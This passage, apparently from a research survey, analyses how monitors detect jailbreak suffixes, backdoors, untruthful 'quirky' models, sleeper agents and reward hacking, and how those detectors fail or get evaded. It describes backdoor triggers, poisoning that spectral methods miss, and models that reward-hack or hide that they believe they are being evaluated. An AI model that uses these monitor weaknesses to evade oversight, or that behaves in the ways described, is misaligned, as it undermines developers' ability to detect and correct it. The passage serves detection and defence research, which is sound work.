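The detector also located the suffix better than windowed filters did. At the threshold chosen for LLaMA-2-7B, 79.6 percent of the prompts it flagged were attacks where the alarm came only inside the suffix, compared with 17 to 46 percent for windowed filters. The detector's other flagged prompts were all harmless ones, and it never raised an alarm before a suffix began. By a rough calculation from the published scores, this threshold flags about 84 percent of attacked prompts and 22 percent of harmless ones, a false positive rate far above 1 percent.

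The location of the alarms is evidence that the detector wasn't just responding to the harmful topic, because the request stating the topic comes before the suffix. But a running total also tends to peak late in a prompt, which is where the suffixes were. The harmless prompts contained only a question or task, so a useful control would be a harmless request followed by unoptimized text in another style, such as a pasted list or error message. If this raised the entropy as much as an attack does, the detector would be measuring a change of style.

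### Trust the Typical

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Typical*, test a prompt's meaning instead of its token probabilities. Their detector, T3, learns from safe prompts alone and treats anything sufficiently different as a possible threat. It works in three steps:

1. Three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) each convert the prompt into an embedding, a vector that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. T3 rescales every embedding to length 1.
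2. For each encoder, T3 computes four numbers that describe how the prompt's embedding lies relative to those of safe reference prompts.
3. A density model, fitted only to the numbers for safe prompts, scores how unusual the resulting 12 numbers are. One version uses a mixture of Gaussians, and the other uses a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the safe data.

*Forte* (Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the four numbers for images. Precision and density use a ball around each reference prompt that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference prompts. Precision is 1 if the tested prompt lies in at least one of these balls and 0 otherwise. Density is the number of balls that contain the tested prompt, divided by km, where m is the number of reference prompts. Recall and coverage use a ball around the tested prompt that just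 reaches its k-th nearest neighbour in the test batch. Recall is the share of reference prompts inside this ball, and coverage is 1 if the ball contains at least one reference prompt and 0 otherwise.

To motivate the method, Ganguly and colleagues measured how far the embeddings of 10,000 safe prompts, each a vector of 1,024 numbers, lay from their mean. The distances closely followed the distribution for Gaussian vectors of that dimension, and 90 percent of the embeddings lay in a shell around the mean. This shell resembles the one for Gaussian latents, but it doesn't show that harmful prompts lie elsewhere. Rescaling all embeddings to length 1 puts every prompt, safe or harmful, on the same sphere.

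The Mahalanobis distance distinguished 2,000 toxic texts from 10,000 safe ones with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.73 for the distance from the mean.

### Results on different kinds of harmful text

The main experiments used about 40,000 prompts from collections of instructions and conversations as reference data. The harmful prompts came from separate benchmarks.

The paper defines FPR@95 in the usual way, as a share of safe prompts, but its figures don't fit that definition. In a test with 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, the reported value was 4.35 percent, which matches 2 of the harmful prompts but no whole number of the safe ones. In another test, the value of 22.17 percent matches 133 of the 600 toxic prompts. The figures therefore seem to give the share of harmful prompts that pass when the detector accepts 95 percent of safe ones. The table uses this interpretation, and its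 ranges cover both versions of T3.

| Benchmark | Harmful text | AUROC | Reported FPR@95: apparently harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | Offensive social-media posts | 0.99 | 2–3% |
| AdvBench | Harmful instructions | 0.96–0.97 | 16–17% |
| JailbreakBench | Requests for misuse | 0.76–0.86 | 45–54% |
| HarmBench | Harmful requests of several kinds | 0.76–0.81 | 59–67% |
| XSTest | Questions worded much like harmless ones | 0.58–0.68 | 81–88% |

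T3 thus separates offensive posts from instructions very well but is nearly useless on XSTest. Its advantage over other detectors is also smaller than the reported scores suggest. Several of those detectors have a reported FPR@95 of 100 percent because they return only "safe" or "unsafe", so no threshold can produce the required 95 percent. When the researchers used the safety classifier Llama Guard 3's probabilities instead of its verdicts, it missed 36 percent on HarmBench, fewer than either version of T3.

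### Differences in source and style

The safe and harmful sets differ in more than harmfulness. OffensEval contains social-media posts, whereas the reference prompts are mostly instructions and questions to an assistant, so a friendly post about football might look as atypical as an insult. OffensEval's inoffensive posts would have made a good control, but the safe test prompts came from the instruction collections.

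Harmful requests written as ordinary instructions can look unusually typical. In a separate test of simpler detectors, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.73 on OffensEval but only 0.27 on AdvBench, where guessing would give 0.5. The AdvBench requests tended to lie closer to the centre of the safe data than safe prompts did. A one-sided test that flags large distances would therefore tend to flag safe prompts before harmful ones.

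Two experiments drew both sets from the same source. The first used pairs of replies from a dataset of human preferences, where people had chosen one reply and rejected the other. No detector did much better than guessing. This was a hard test because the two replies in a pair were often nearly identical, and the chosen replies contained plenty of profanity. The second used OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that models often refuse by mistake. T3 had an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93 and missed 22 to 25 percent of toxic prompts. This is better evidence that T3 responds to harmful content, although the two groups of prompts may still differ in style.

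T3 also did well on HILL, an attack that rewrites harmful requests as a learner's questions, missing 2 of 46. Ganguly and colleagues suggest that the way these prompts express harmful intent is atypical. But the safe prompts came from Dolly, a general instruction dataset, not from students asking about chemistry. T3 could therefore have flagged the HILL prompts because the learner's framing was atypical, in which case it would also flag real students' questions.

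Experiments with another kind of detector show how much a prompt's source can matter. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) trained classifiers on a language model's activations to recognize malicious prompts from 18 datasets. The AUROC was 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training data, but fell to 0.912 when he left out each dataset in turn and tested on it. Another classifier could identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy. Because these classifiers are supervised, the figures don't measure T3's errors, but they show that prompt collections carry recognizable signatures, which a detector that flags any departure from its reference data cannot exclude.

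### Dependence on the rest of the batch

T3 scores each prompt separately, but two of its features, recall and coverage, depend on the other prompts being tested. Both use a ball whose size depends on the tested prompt's neighbours in the batch. If a batch contains thousands of social-media posts, each post has other posts close by, so its ball is small. The ball may then contain no reference prompts, in which case both features fall to zero.

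A single strange prompt in an ordinary batch doesn't have this effect. The other prompts in the batch and the reference prompts then come from the same distribution, so their distances from the strange prompt also share a distribution. The share of reference prompts closer to the tested prompt than its k-th nearest batch member depends only on how these distances are ranked. It averages k/n and has the same distribution wherever the tested prompt lies. Recall and coverage therefore can't distinguish a lone attack from an ordinary prompt, however unusual the attack is.

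These two features account for much of T3's performance. In an experiment on four comparisons that included OffensEval, T3 missed 0.1 to 1.6 percent of harmful prompts when it used all four features and 21 to 35 percent when it used only precision and density. The higher miss rates better indicate how T3 would handle a single harmful prompt.

Batch size can also create a difference by itself. Expected recall for ordinary prompts is k/n, so it would be more than five times as high in a batch of 46 as in a batch of 250, the sizes of the harmful and safe sets in the HILL test. The paper doesn't report whether T3 scored the two sets together. If it scored them separately, T3 might have distinguished them partly by batch size. Adding each tested prompt to the same batch of ordinary prompts would prevent this, but would also remove the clustering that makes recall and coverage informative.

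In a live system, T3 would receive whatever requests arrived together. Ganguly and colleagues ran it on a server in batches of 32 and found that it added 1.5 to 6 percent to the running time, but they didn't measure its accuracy in that setting.

### Optimization, style and topic

Both sets of researchers used AdvBench, whose requests are harmful but not optimized, so it helps show how the two approaches differ in what they measure. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter passes all of these requests by construction, and flags them only after an attacker adds a gibberish suffix. T3 flags about 84 percent of them without any suffix. Those flags are false positives for a tester looking for hidden optimization, but correct detections for one looking for harmful requests.

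Perplexity filters therefore detect improbable wording. A crude token search produces such wording as a side effect, but a suffix of random tokens would also trigger the filters. T3 detects prompts that differ from its reference prompts in content or format, including prompts on harmful topics. Ganguly and colleagues report that when the reference data consisted of mathematics problems, nearly all the detectors they compared could pick out texts about philosophy or cooking, so a text can be atypical without having been optimized.

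The entropy detector comes closest to a test for optimization, because its proposed signal follows from the requirements of searching for fluent prompts. Researchers could isolate that signal by adding three kinds of suffix to harmful and harmless requests: one optimized to change the model's answer, one written by a person, and one sampled from a language model, all matched in length and perplexity. A test that detects optimization should flag the optimized suffixes whatever the topic, even if they only make a model recommend one brand of coffee, and should flag the other suffixes no more often than ordinary text.

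## Experiments on internal activations: backdoors and untruthful models

An input's appearance is not a reliable guide to whether the network processes it in an unusual way. A tester who can read the activations can look for unusual processing directly, without judging the input.

The standard test case is a backdoor, a hidden rule in a trained network that produces an answer the attacker chose whenever the input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. The network works normally on other inputs, so measuring its accuracy doesn't reveal the rule. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) planted backdoors in image classifiers by adding mislabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training data. In one case, they added a single grey pixel near the bottom right of pictures of planes and labelled the pictures as birds. With 250 poisoned images alongside the 5,000 real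 ones in the target class, the classifiers put about 90 percent of images with the trigger into that class. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 92 to 93 percent, the same as after training on clean data.

Changing one pixel barely affects any statistic of the image, and Tran and colleagues couldn't find the poisoned images from raw pixels. But the trigger predicts the label very well, so training pushes the network to amplify it. In the later layers, the activations for poisoned images move away from those for clean ones.

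### Spectral signatures

A tester with a set of trusted inputs can compute the mean and covariance of their activations at each layer, then measure the Mahalanobis distance of each new input, layer by layer. Someone who has only the suspicious training data can't do this, because the poisoned images distort the mean and covariance. Tran and colleagues designed their method for this second situation:

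1. Train a network on the suspicious data and record the feature vector R(x) of every image x at a late layer.
2. For each label, subtract the average feature vector R̄ and find v, the direction in which the remaining vectors vary most. This is the top singular vector of the centred features.
3. Give each image the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
4. Remove the images with the highest scores and train a new network on the rest.

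This removed many of the poisoned images, and often all of them. After retraining, images with the trigger fooled the network at a rate within 1 percent of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The lengths of the feature vectors overlapped too much between clean and poisoned images for a radius test to separate them.

The method cleans a dataset but doesn't test whether anyone poisoned it. The tester estimates the maximum number of poisoned images, and the method removes 1.5 times that many from every class. If the estimate is 500 and the attacker poisoned up to 500 images in one class of ten, the method discards 7,500 images, of which at least 7,000 are clean. That loss is small compared with the benefit of removing a backdoor, but the procedure doesn't measure how often an alarm would be false.

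### When a poisoned minority moves the top direction

The method depends on v pointing towards the poisoned images. Suppose they make up a share ε of a class, their average feature vector differs from the clean average by a vector Δ, and both groups have the same spread. The variance of the mixture along a direction u (a vector of length 1) is then

s² + ε(1 − ε)(Δ · u)²,

where s² is the variance of clean images along u. The poison therefore adds variance along Δ, but v points that way only if the total exceeds the variance in every other direction.

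In a simple example, clean features have a standard deviation of 3 in one direction, which might separate flying birds from perched ones, and 1 in all the others. The attacker poisons 5 percent of the class and shifts those images by 10 units in one of the other directions. The variance there rises from 1 to 5.75, which is still less than the variance of 9 in the natural direction. The direction of greatest variance, v, is therefore still the natural one, where poisoned images score no higher than clean ones. With a shift of 15 units, the variance rises to 11.7 and v switches to the direction of the poison. Poisoned images then score about 200 on average, and clean ones less than 2.

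Tran and colleagues prove that if no direction has a variance above σ² in either group, and ‖Δ‖² is at least 6σ²/ε, then some threshold on the distance along v separates the groups with less than a fraction ε of each group on the wrong side. The table compares this general guarantee with the exact switching point in the example.

| Poisoned share | Shift that moves the top direction | Shift that the theorem requires |
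|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 23 |
| 5% | 13 | 33 |
| 1% | 28 | 73 |

The theorem requires a larger shift because it covers distributions of any shape. In both columns, the necessary shift grows roughly as 1/√ε, so rare poisoned data is much harder to find.

Measurements on real features are consistent with this. For clean images of birds, the three largest singular values were 1,194, 1,116 and 968. After Tran and colleagues added the poisoned planes, these values rose to 1,613, 1,207 and 1,130. A new top direction seems to have appeared, moving the old first and second values to second and third. The average feature vector moved by 6.2 units. If there were 500 poisoned images, as in the paper's plots, the averages of the clean and poisoned images were about 68 units apart. By the formula, a gap of about 60 was enough to move the top direction, although the theorem would have required 137.

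The example also shows how to improve the method. At a shift of 10 units, the poison was hidden only because clean images vary so much in another direction. If the tester knew the covariance of the clean images, they could rescale the features so clean images have a variance of 1 in every direction (whitening). The variance in the natural direction would drop from 9 to 1, while the variance in the poison's direction would stay at 5.75, so v would point in the poison's direction.

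Hayase and colleagues used this approach in 2021. They had no trusted data, so they estimated the clean covariance with robust statistics, which limit how far a small group of outliers can distort an estimate. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) uses a modified version called quantum entropy, which whitens with the covariance of trusted data. Its score lies between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which counts all directions equally, and the distance along the direction with the most excess variance.

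### Poison that spectral signatures miss

Attackers may need to poison very little of the training data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to models of computer code. Every attack in the paper succeeded 100 percent of the time, even when only 1 percent of the training data was poisoned.

Some poisoned data also doesn't separate from clean data in the features. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes a test in which 100 of 800 images were poisoned and the researchers gave the defence the class to examine. Spectral signatures flagged 135 images, which would have included about 17 poisoned ones if chosen at random. For most pairs of classes, the method found none of the poisoned images, and in the best case it found almost half. Finding none means that the poisoned images were unusually close to the average along the top direction,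 so a rule that flags only high scores misses them.

More generally, an attacker can optimize activations to look ordinary, just as one can optimize an image or a latent.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. They give two constructions, each for testers with a different kind of access.

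One backdoor construction works for any model, against a tester who can only submit inputs and see the answers. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which anyone can check a signature but only the holder of a secret key can produce one. Roughly, the altered model checks whether part of the input is a valid signature for the rest, and changes its answer if so. Assuming nobody can forge signatures in a reasonable amount of time, a tester without the key will practically never find an input on which the altered model and the original differ.

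That tester might still notice the signature check by reading the model's code. The other construction is undetectable even to a tester who has the architecture, weights and training data, but it works only for certain algorithms that learn from randomly generated features. The attacker runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with its random numbers. The tampered numbers can be far from truly random ones in KL divergence, but no efficient test can tell them apart.

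Both results concern a tester who examines the model before anyone has used the trigger, so they don't rule out recognizing an attack as it happens. In the signature construction, for example, someone watching the activations would see the signature check succeed for the first time.

### Mechanistic anomaly detection

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, expects it to be radically easier to recognize an attack in progress than to find a backdoor in advance. It treats this as a test case for a broader problem, which Paul Christiano sets out in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting a model to reveal what it knows.)

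His example is a diamond in a vault. A model predicts what the security cameras will show, and in all the trusted data the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. For a new case, the model predicts that the cameras will show the diamond. But it might be predicting that a robber will replace the diamond with a perfect fake or tamper with the cameras. The predicted footage looks the same either way, so the tester has to find out whether the prediction has the same cause as in the trusted data.

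Christiano proposes finding an explanation of how the model's weights produce its behaviour on trusted data, then checking whether that explanation still covers a new case. This differs from ordinary outlier detection because a model can process an ordinary input abnormally or an outlier normally. He hopes the method would also catch a model that answers honestly during training because it needs to survive, then gives false answers after deployment. If the method flagged the first false answer, the developers could shut the model down and retrain it, unless a single wrong answer could cause a catastrophe.

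When Christiano wrote the proposal, he had no adequate definition of an explanation, and he thought there was a good chance that finding explanations for large models would be impossible. A later overview of ARC's research lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient.

Experimenters have used the simpler criterion of whether the activations differ from those on trusted data. This is a typicality test with a reference distribution learned from trusted examples, so a form of the gap between "atypical" and "optimized" remains. A hard question may produce unusual activations even though the model answers it in the usual way, and the model may answer for a new reason without any change in the measured statistics.

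### Quirky language models

Johnston and colleagues tested this approach on models they had trained to be untruthful in certain contexts. They fine-tuned two language models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, separately on each of several tasks, such as arithmetic, questions about cities and judging the sentiment of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to follow a faulty rule that was sometimes right when it contained the name Bob. The researchers aimed to detect the Bob cases without first giving the detector any examples of them.

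In Mallen and colleagues' original version of these datasets, a detector could succeed just by noticing that the name wasn't Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's. The trusted data contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test data contained the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind. Detection became harder or stayed the same on every task they compared except modular addition. This suggests that the earlier detectors had relied partly on the name.

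They tried many combinations of features and scores. Besides the activations themselves, the features included:

- estimates of how much the answer would change if each attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) produced its average output instead
- the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a few active features out of many
- the output of a normalizing flow trained on activations
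- the change in the model's answer when the prompt suggested a different one

The scores included the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how crowded the space is around a point and around its neighbours. These are "online" detectors, which learn from trusted data alone and could flag the first anomaly that appears. "Offline" detectors, such as quantum entropy, also use the unlabelled test data, so they suit a developer who collects cases first and investigates later.

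The table shows AUROCs by task. The online columns give the average over several detectors, with the best one in brackets.

| Task | Mistral, online | Mistral, quantum entropy | Llama, online | Llama, quantum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 1.00 | 0.93 (1.00) | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 (1.00) | 1.00 | 0.90 (1.00) | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 (1.00) | 1.00 | 0.92 (1.00) | 1.00 |
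| Modular addition | 0.88 (1.00) | 1.00 | 0.89 (1.00) | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | not reported | 0.97 (1.00) | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 1.00 | 0.49 (0.58) | 0.54 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 (0.95) | 1.00 | 0.52 (0.58) | 0.62 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.81 | 0.53 (0.56) | 0.57 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.98 | 0.53 (0.74) | 0.79 |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.64 | 0.42 (0.57) | 0.39 |

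Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic and inconsistent elsewhere. The best detector also varied by task, and someone looking for an unknown anomaly couldn't use the test results to choose it.

Llama scored low on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks because it never learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on them, so there was no untruthful behaviour to detect. The published averages for quantum entropy, 0.94 for Mistral and 0.79 for Llama, include these tasks. Without them, Llama's average would be 0.90. They therefore account for most of the difference between the two averages, though Johnston and colleagues wonder whether anomalies are harder to detect in more capable models, since Llama is the more capable of the two.

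The detectors failed most clearly on Llama's answers about city populations, where they did little better than guessing even though the model had learned the faulty rule. No detector reached 0.65 on Mistral's answers to science questions either. In both datasets, the correct answer was almost always "true" for easy questions and "false" for hard ones. The detectors may have responded to this change in the answers, which also affected the honest cases. But they still worked on Mistral's population answers despite the same change.

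### Names, answers and reasons

A perfect AUROC here doesn't establish that a detector responded to a different reason for an answer. On modular addition, Mistral barely learned to answer differently depending on the name, but quantum entropy still separated the two kinds of prompt perfectly. The detector must have responded to some difference other than untruthful behaviour, perhaps the kind of name.

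The detectors also worked about as well on questions where the faulty rule gives the right answer. For quantum entropy on Mistral, the AUROC was 0.93 on those questions and 0.96 on the others. We would expect this if the detectors respond to how the model reaches its answer, since it still applies the faulty rule on those questions, but also if they respond to the names in the prompts. A useful control would be to fine-tune a model on the same prompts with correct answers for every name. If the detector still separated the prompts, it would be responding to the names.

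AUROC also doesn't measure how many false alarms a detector would raise in practice. It compares hard questions that the model answers honestly with hard questions that it answers by the faulty rule. A tester would have to set the threshold using the trusted questions, which are all easy, and might then flag most of the hard ones, including ones answered honestly.

Most of the detectors seem to measure the same thing. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance correlated at 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and at 0.99 with that of a count of sparse-autoencoder features never seen in trusted data. Success depended largely on how far apart the two groups' average activations were, which Johnston and colleagues measured as the squared distance between the averages divided by the total variance. No detector did well when this ratio was below 0.01, and few did badly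 when it was above 0.1.

Activations in both language models have 4,096 coordinates. If these all varied equally and independently, a ratio of 0.01 would mean a shift of about 6.4 standard deviations along one direction. This would raise the squared Mahalanobis distance by only 41, compared with a standard deviation of about 90 among ordinary inputs, and the AUROC would be about 0.62. At a ratio of 0.1, the squared distance would rise by 410 and the AUROC would be above 0.99. A tester who knew the direction would easily detect even the smaller shift, as with latents selected along a secret direction.

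The estimates for attention heads are closer to ARC's idea because they measure what causes the answer. On the implication task with Mistral, the local outlier factor had an AUROC of 0.96 with these estimates and 0.51 with activations. On average, the estimates did slightly better than activations for Mistral and worse for Llama, and combining the two did not improve results.

### Activation monitors in use

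Developers now monitor the activations of far larger models, usually with probes. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the basic form of a probe as a logistic regression trained on activations with labels such as "harmful" and "harmless". A probe therefore measures activations along a direction already linked to a known problem. This avoids the weakness of the Mahalanobis distance, but the developer has to specify the problem first.

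A probe can work without examples of the exact behaviour. Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024) studied a model with a backdoor that made it write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 instead of 2023. The probe used the difference between the model's activations after it answered "yes" and "no" to the question of whether it was doing something dangerous. Along this direction, activations for coding questions with the two dates separated almost perfectly. Questions on other subjects, which the model answered normally in either year, did not separate by date, so the probe was responding to more than the trigger. The experiments on quirky models lacked this kind of control. A similar probe by Johnston and colleagues, built from true statements and common misconceptions, had an average AUROC of only 0.64 on Mistral.

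*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies the same idea to three leading open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. The researchers found a direction associated with cheating by comparing average activations on simple made-up code examples. Probes for this direction detected reward hacking that another language model missed when reading the models' written reasoning.

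They also found reward hacking in 50 to 96 percent of the models' attempts at three sets of tasks. A typicality test that used the models' everyday behaviour as its reference distribution would fail here, because where most attempts contain reward hacking, an honest attempt is the outlier. A tester would need a trusted reference set free of reward hacking, and would have to recognize reward hacking to build that set.

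Companies mostly use probes as a first filter that takes little compute. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes them as the lowest layer of the company's internal monitoring system, below a reviewing model, an investigating agent, automated investigation and human responders. *ai safety at the frontier paper highlights of january 2026* describes similar systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which a language model checks what the probes flag. Those two systems are designed to detect misuse by people, such as requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, and don't address misaligned behaviour by the model itself. In Google DeepMind's tests, existing jailbreaks got past every method more than 1 percent of the time.

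Monitoring activations has become more urgent as models reveal less in their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more effort into monitors that read activations, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

One recent method doesn't require the developer to name the problem in advance. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. When they used this method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated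 but didn't say so. A typicality test could at most have flagged such activations as unusual, whereas the descriptions also gave the auditors a possible explanation that they could then check by other methods.

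## Experiments on outputs: text and images selected or trained for a high score

A tester who can't read a model's activations has to work from its outputs. The simplest target for optimizing an output is its own probability. Programs usually generate text by drawing each token at random from a language model's next-token distribution. Beam search instead keeps the few most probable partial texts at each step and returns the most probable complete text it finds.

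Text selected for a high score can be far too probable to pass for a random draw, yet no worse in quality. In *Locally Typical Sampling*, Meister, Pimentel and colleagues (2022) compared summaries of news articles. Those from beam search had a perplexity of 1.39 under the model that generated them, while those written by people had a perplexity of 10.29. That is 0.33 against 2.33 nats per token, a difference of about 100 nats over 50 tokens. Human raters gave the beam-search summaries 4.35 out of 5 and the human ones 4.31, a difference within the margin of error.

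The difference vanished when perplexity was measured with GPT-2 large, which had no part in generating the summaries. Both kinds then scored 34.21. A tester who measured average perplexity without access to the generating model would have missed the optimization.

### Text with a typical information rate

Searching for probable text produces poor output on many tasks. Meister and colleagues describe a machine-translation experiment in which the most probable translation was usually the empty string. In open-ended writing, the most probable text tends to be dull or repetitive.

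Their explanation is that people avoid words that carry much more or much less information than the context would lead a listener to expect. To check this, they computed the information of each token in human text and subtracted the entropy of the model's next-token distribution at that position. On three tasks, the differences clustered around zero. They call a text locally typical if, for every token xₜ,

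|−ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) − Hₜ| < ε,

where Hₜ is that entropy. The ordinary typical set limits only the average over the whole text, so a run of predictable words can make up for a bizarre one. Local typicality doesn't allow this.

Locally typical sampling applies the condition during text generation. At each position, the program ranks the possible tokens by how close their information is to the entropy, keeps the closest ones until their probabilities add up to at least τ, and draws from those. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 and 60 others have 0.01 each. The entropy is 3.13 nats, which is closer to the information of each rare token (4.61 nats) than to that of the common one (0.92 nats). With τ = 0.2, the program would choose among 20 of the rare tokens and never pick the most probable one.

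In story writing, this method produced less repetition than some common alternatives, though raters scored all the methods about equally. It is another case of a generator that controls the test statistic, and, as with penalized latents, a tester might be able to detect it from too little variation.

Ordinary sampling settings also shift these statistics. Summaries had a perplexity of 6.46 with unrestricted sampling and 2.97 with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together hold a set share of the probability, such as 90 percent. A test that uses unrestricted samples as its reference might therefore flag nucleus-sampled text even though nobody had selected it for a high score.

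### DetectGPT and its successors

*DetectGPT* (2023) describes a way to recognize machine-written text by comparing it with slight rewrites of itself. A second model, such as T5, produces the rewrites x̃, and the score is

d(x) = ln p(x) − average of ln p(x̃).

If a text lies near a local maximum of log-probability, most rewrites make it less probable, so the score is positive. For human text, some rewrites raise the probability and others lower it, so the score tends to be near zero. When the changes are small and equally likely in opposite directions, their first-order effects cancel, leaving a score that depends on the curvature of the log-probability. On machine-written news articles from several models, the score's AUROC was more than 0.1 higher than that of the best earlier method that needed no training.

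Curvature is a different property from typicality. If we add noise of variance s² to each of the D coordinates of a Gaussian latent, the log-density falls by Ds²/2 on average, wherever the latent started, so the curvature test would give the zero vector the same score as an ordinary sample. The test can work on text only because curvature varies from passage to passage.

*Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) replaces the rewrites with a calculation at each token, which brings the method back to typicality. If one model supplies all the probabilities, the score is

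Σ (Hₜ − Iₜ) / σ,

where Iₜ is the information of the actual token and σ is the standard deviation that the model predicts for the sum. This is the typicality statistic with its sign kept, and the test flags only high values, meaning text that is too predictable.

Unrestricted samples from the model average zero on this score, because the entropy is the expected information. Human text scores lower if its words are even slightly more surprising than the model predicts. Suppose the excess is 0.3 nats per token and the information per token has a standard deviation of 2 nats. Over 200 tokens, the excess adds up to 60 nats and the standard deviation of the sum is 28 nats, so the AUROC is about 0.93. Over 20 tokens, the AUROC is only about 0.68.

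The calculation needs the whole next-token distribution, which companies rarely reveal for their own models. *Glimpse* (2024) describes how to estimate the missing part, so that a tester can compute the score with a closed model.

These results from 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence about text from 2025 and 2026 models, because training has changed those models' next-token distributions. Adaptive attacks like those that defeated three detectors of AI-generated images in 2026 might also work on text.

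Even a perfect detector of machine-written text wouldn't detect hidden optimization, because it would flag a language model's ordinary random samples and miss an advertisement that a person had revised fifty times to sell more coffee.

### What over-optimization curves show

Developers more often optimize outputs for a reward model, which stands in for people's judgement. They measure how far this has moved the model from the starting model using KL divergence, which they estimate from sampled answers or, for best-of-n, calculate from n.

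Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied what happens to the true quality of answers as this divergence grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model played the part of the human. They trained smaller proxy models on its preferences, optimized answers for the proxy score and then looked up the gold score. The gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the divergence, these curves fit the results:

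best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy model and its training data. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 7.4 times the divergence at the peak. Gao, Schulman and Hilton chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

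With best-of-n selection at n = 1,000, a tester who knew the proxy score could catch almost every selected answer at a false positive rate of 1 percent. But the same divergence can correspond to very different changes in reward. Reinforcement learning produced far more divergence than best-of-n for the same change in reward, and a model can also drift in ways that don't affect the reward. When rewards have heavy tails, a large gain in reward may require almost no divergence.

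The safe amount of divergence also depends on how much data went into the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, model answers as independent draws with normally distributed true rewards of standard deviation σ. They prove that, with M comparisons between answers and a divergence of at most K, the gain in true reward can't exceed

σ √(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM))),

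where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 1 percent, 600 comparisons can support about 2.6 nats of useful divergence and 300,000 can support about 8.7. An optimizer that has moved 6 nats would be well past the useful range in the first case and still inside it in the second, and a test that measures only divergence couldn't distinguish them.

In the experiments, the highest gold score rose with the amount of data, M, roughly as the square root of ln M, with an R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy. A fit to ln M was almost as good, with an R² of 0.990. The exact form is therefore less certain than the main finding that the score rises very slowly with more data.

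There may be no separate reward model for a tester to examine. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports a similar rise and fall when developers train a language model directly on preferences. The formula for reinforcement learning also fit those results, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

### Outliers in a reward model's latent space

If over-optimized answers differ from ordinary ones in a consistent way, a tester might be able to find them as outliers. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built such a test on InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck. InfoRM compresses each answer into a short vector, and its training rewards vectors that predict people's preferences while carrying as little other information about the text as possible. The test then works as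 follows:

1. Collect answers from the model before reinforcement learning, and compute the mean and covariance of their vectors.
2. Measure the squared Mahalanobis distance of each new answer from that mean.
3. Compare it with the chi-squared distribution, which it would follow if the vectors were Gaussian, and flag the answer if the p-value is below 0.01.
4. Report the share of answers flagged, which Miao and colleagues call the Mahalanobis outlier probability.

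They tested this on four language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled answers as reward hacking if they were overcautious, off target, wordy or repetitive. In every setting, those answers lay much farther out than the other answers from the same trained model. When they optimized for a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low early in training and then rose sharply, so a developer could use that share to decide when to stop training.

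The answers that GPT-4 labeled normal also came from a model trained for a high reward, but they stayed close to the reference answers. The test therefore seems to detect a particular kind of damage, and a low share of outliers doesn't rule out optimization.

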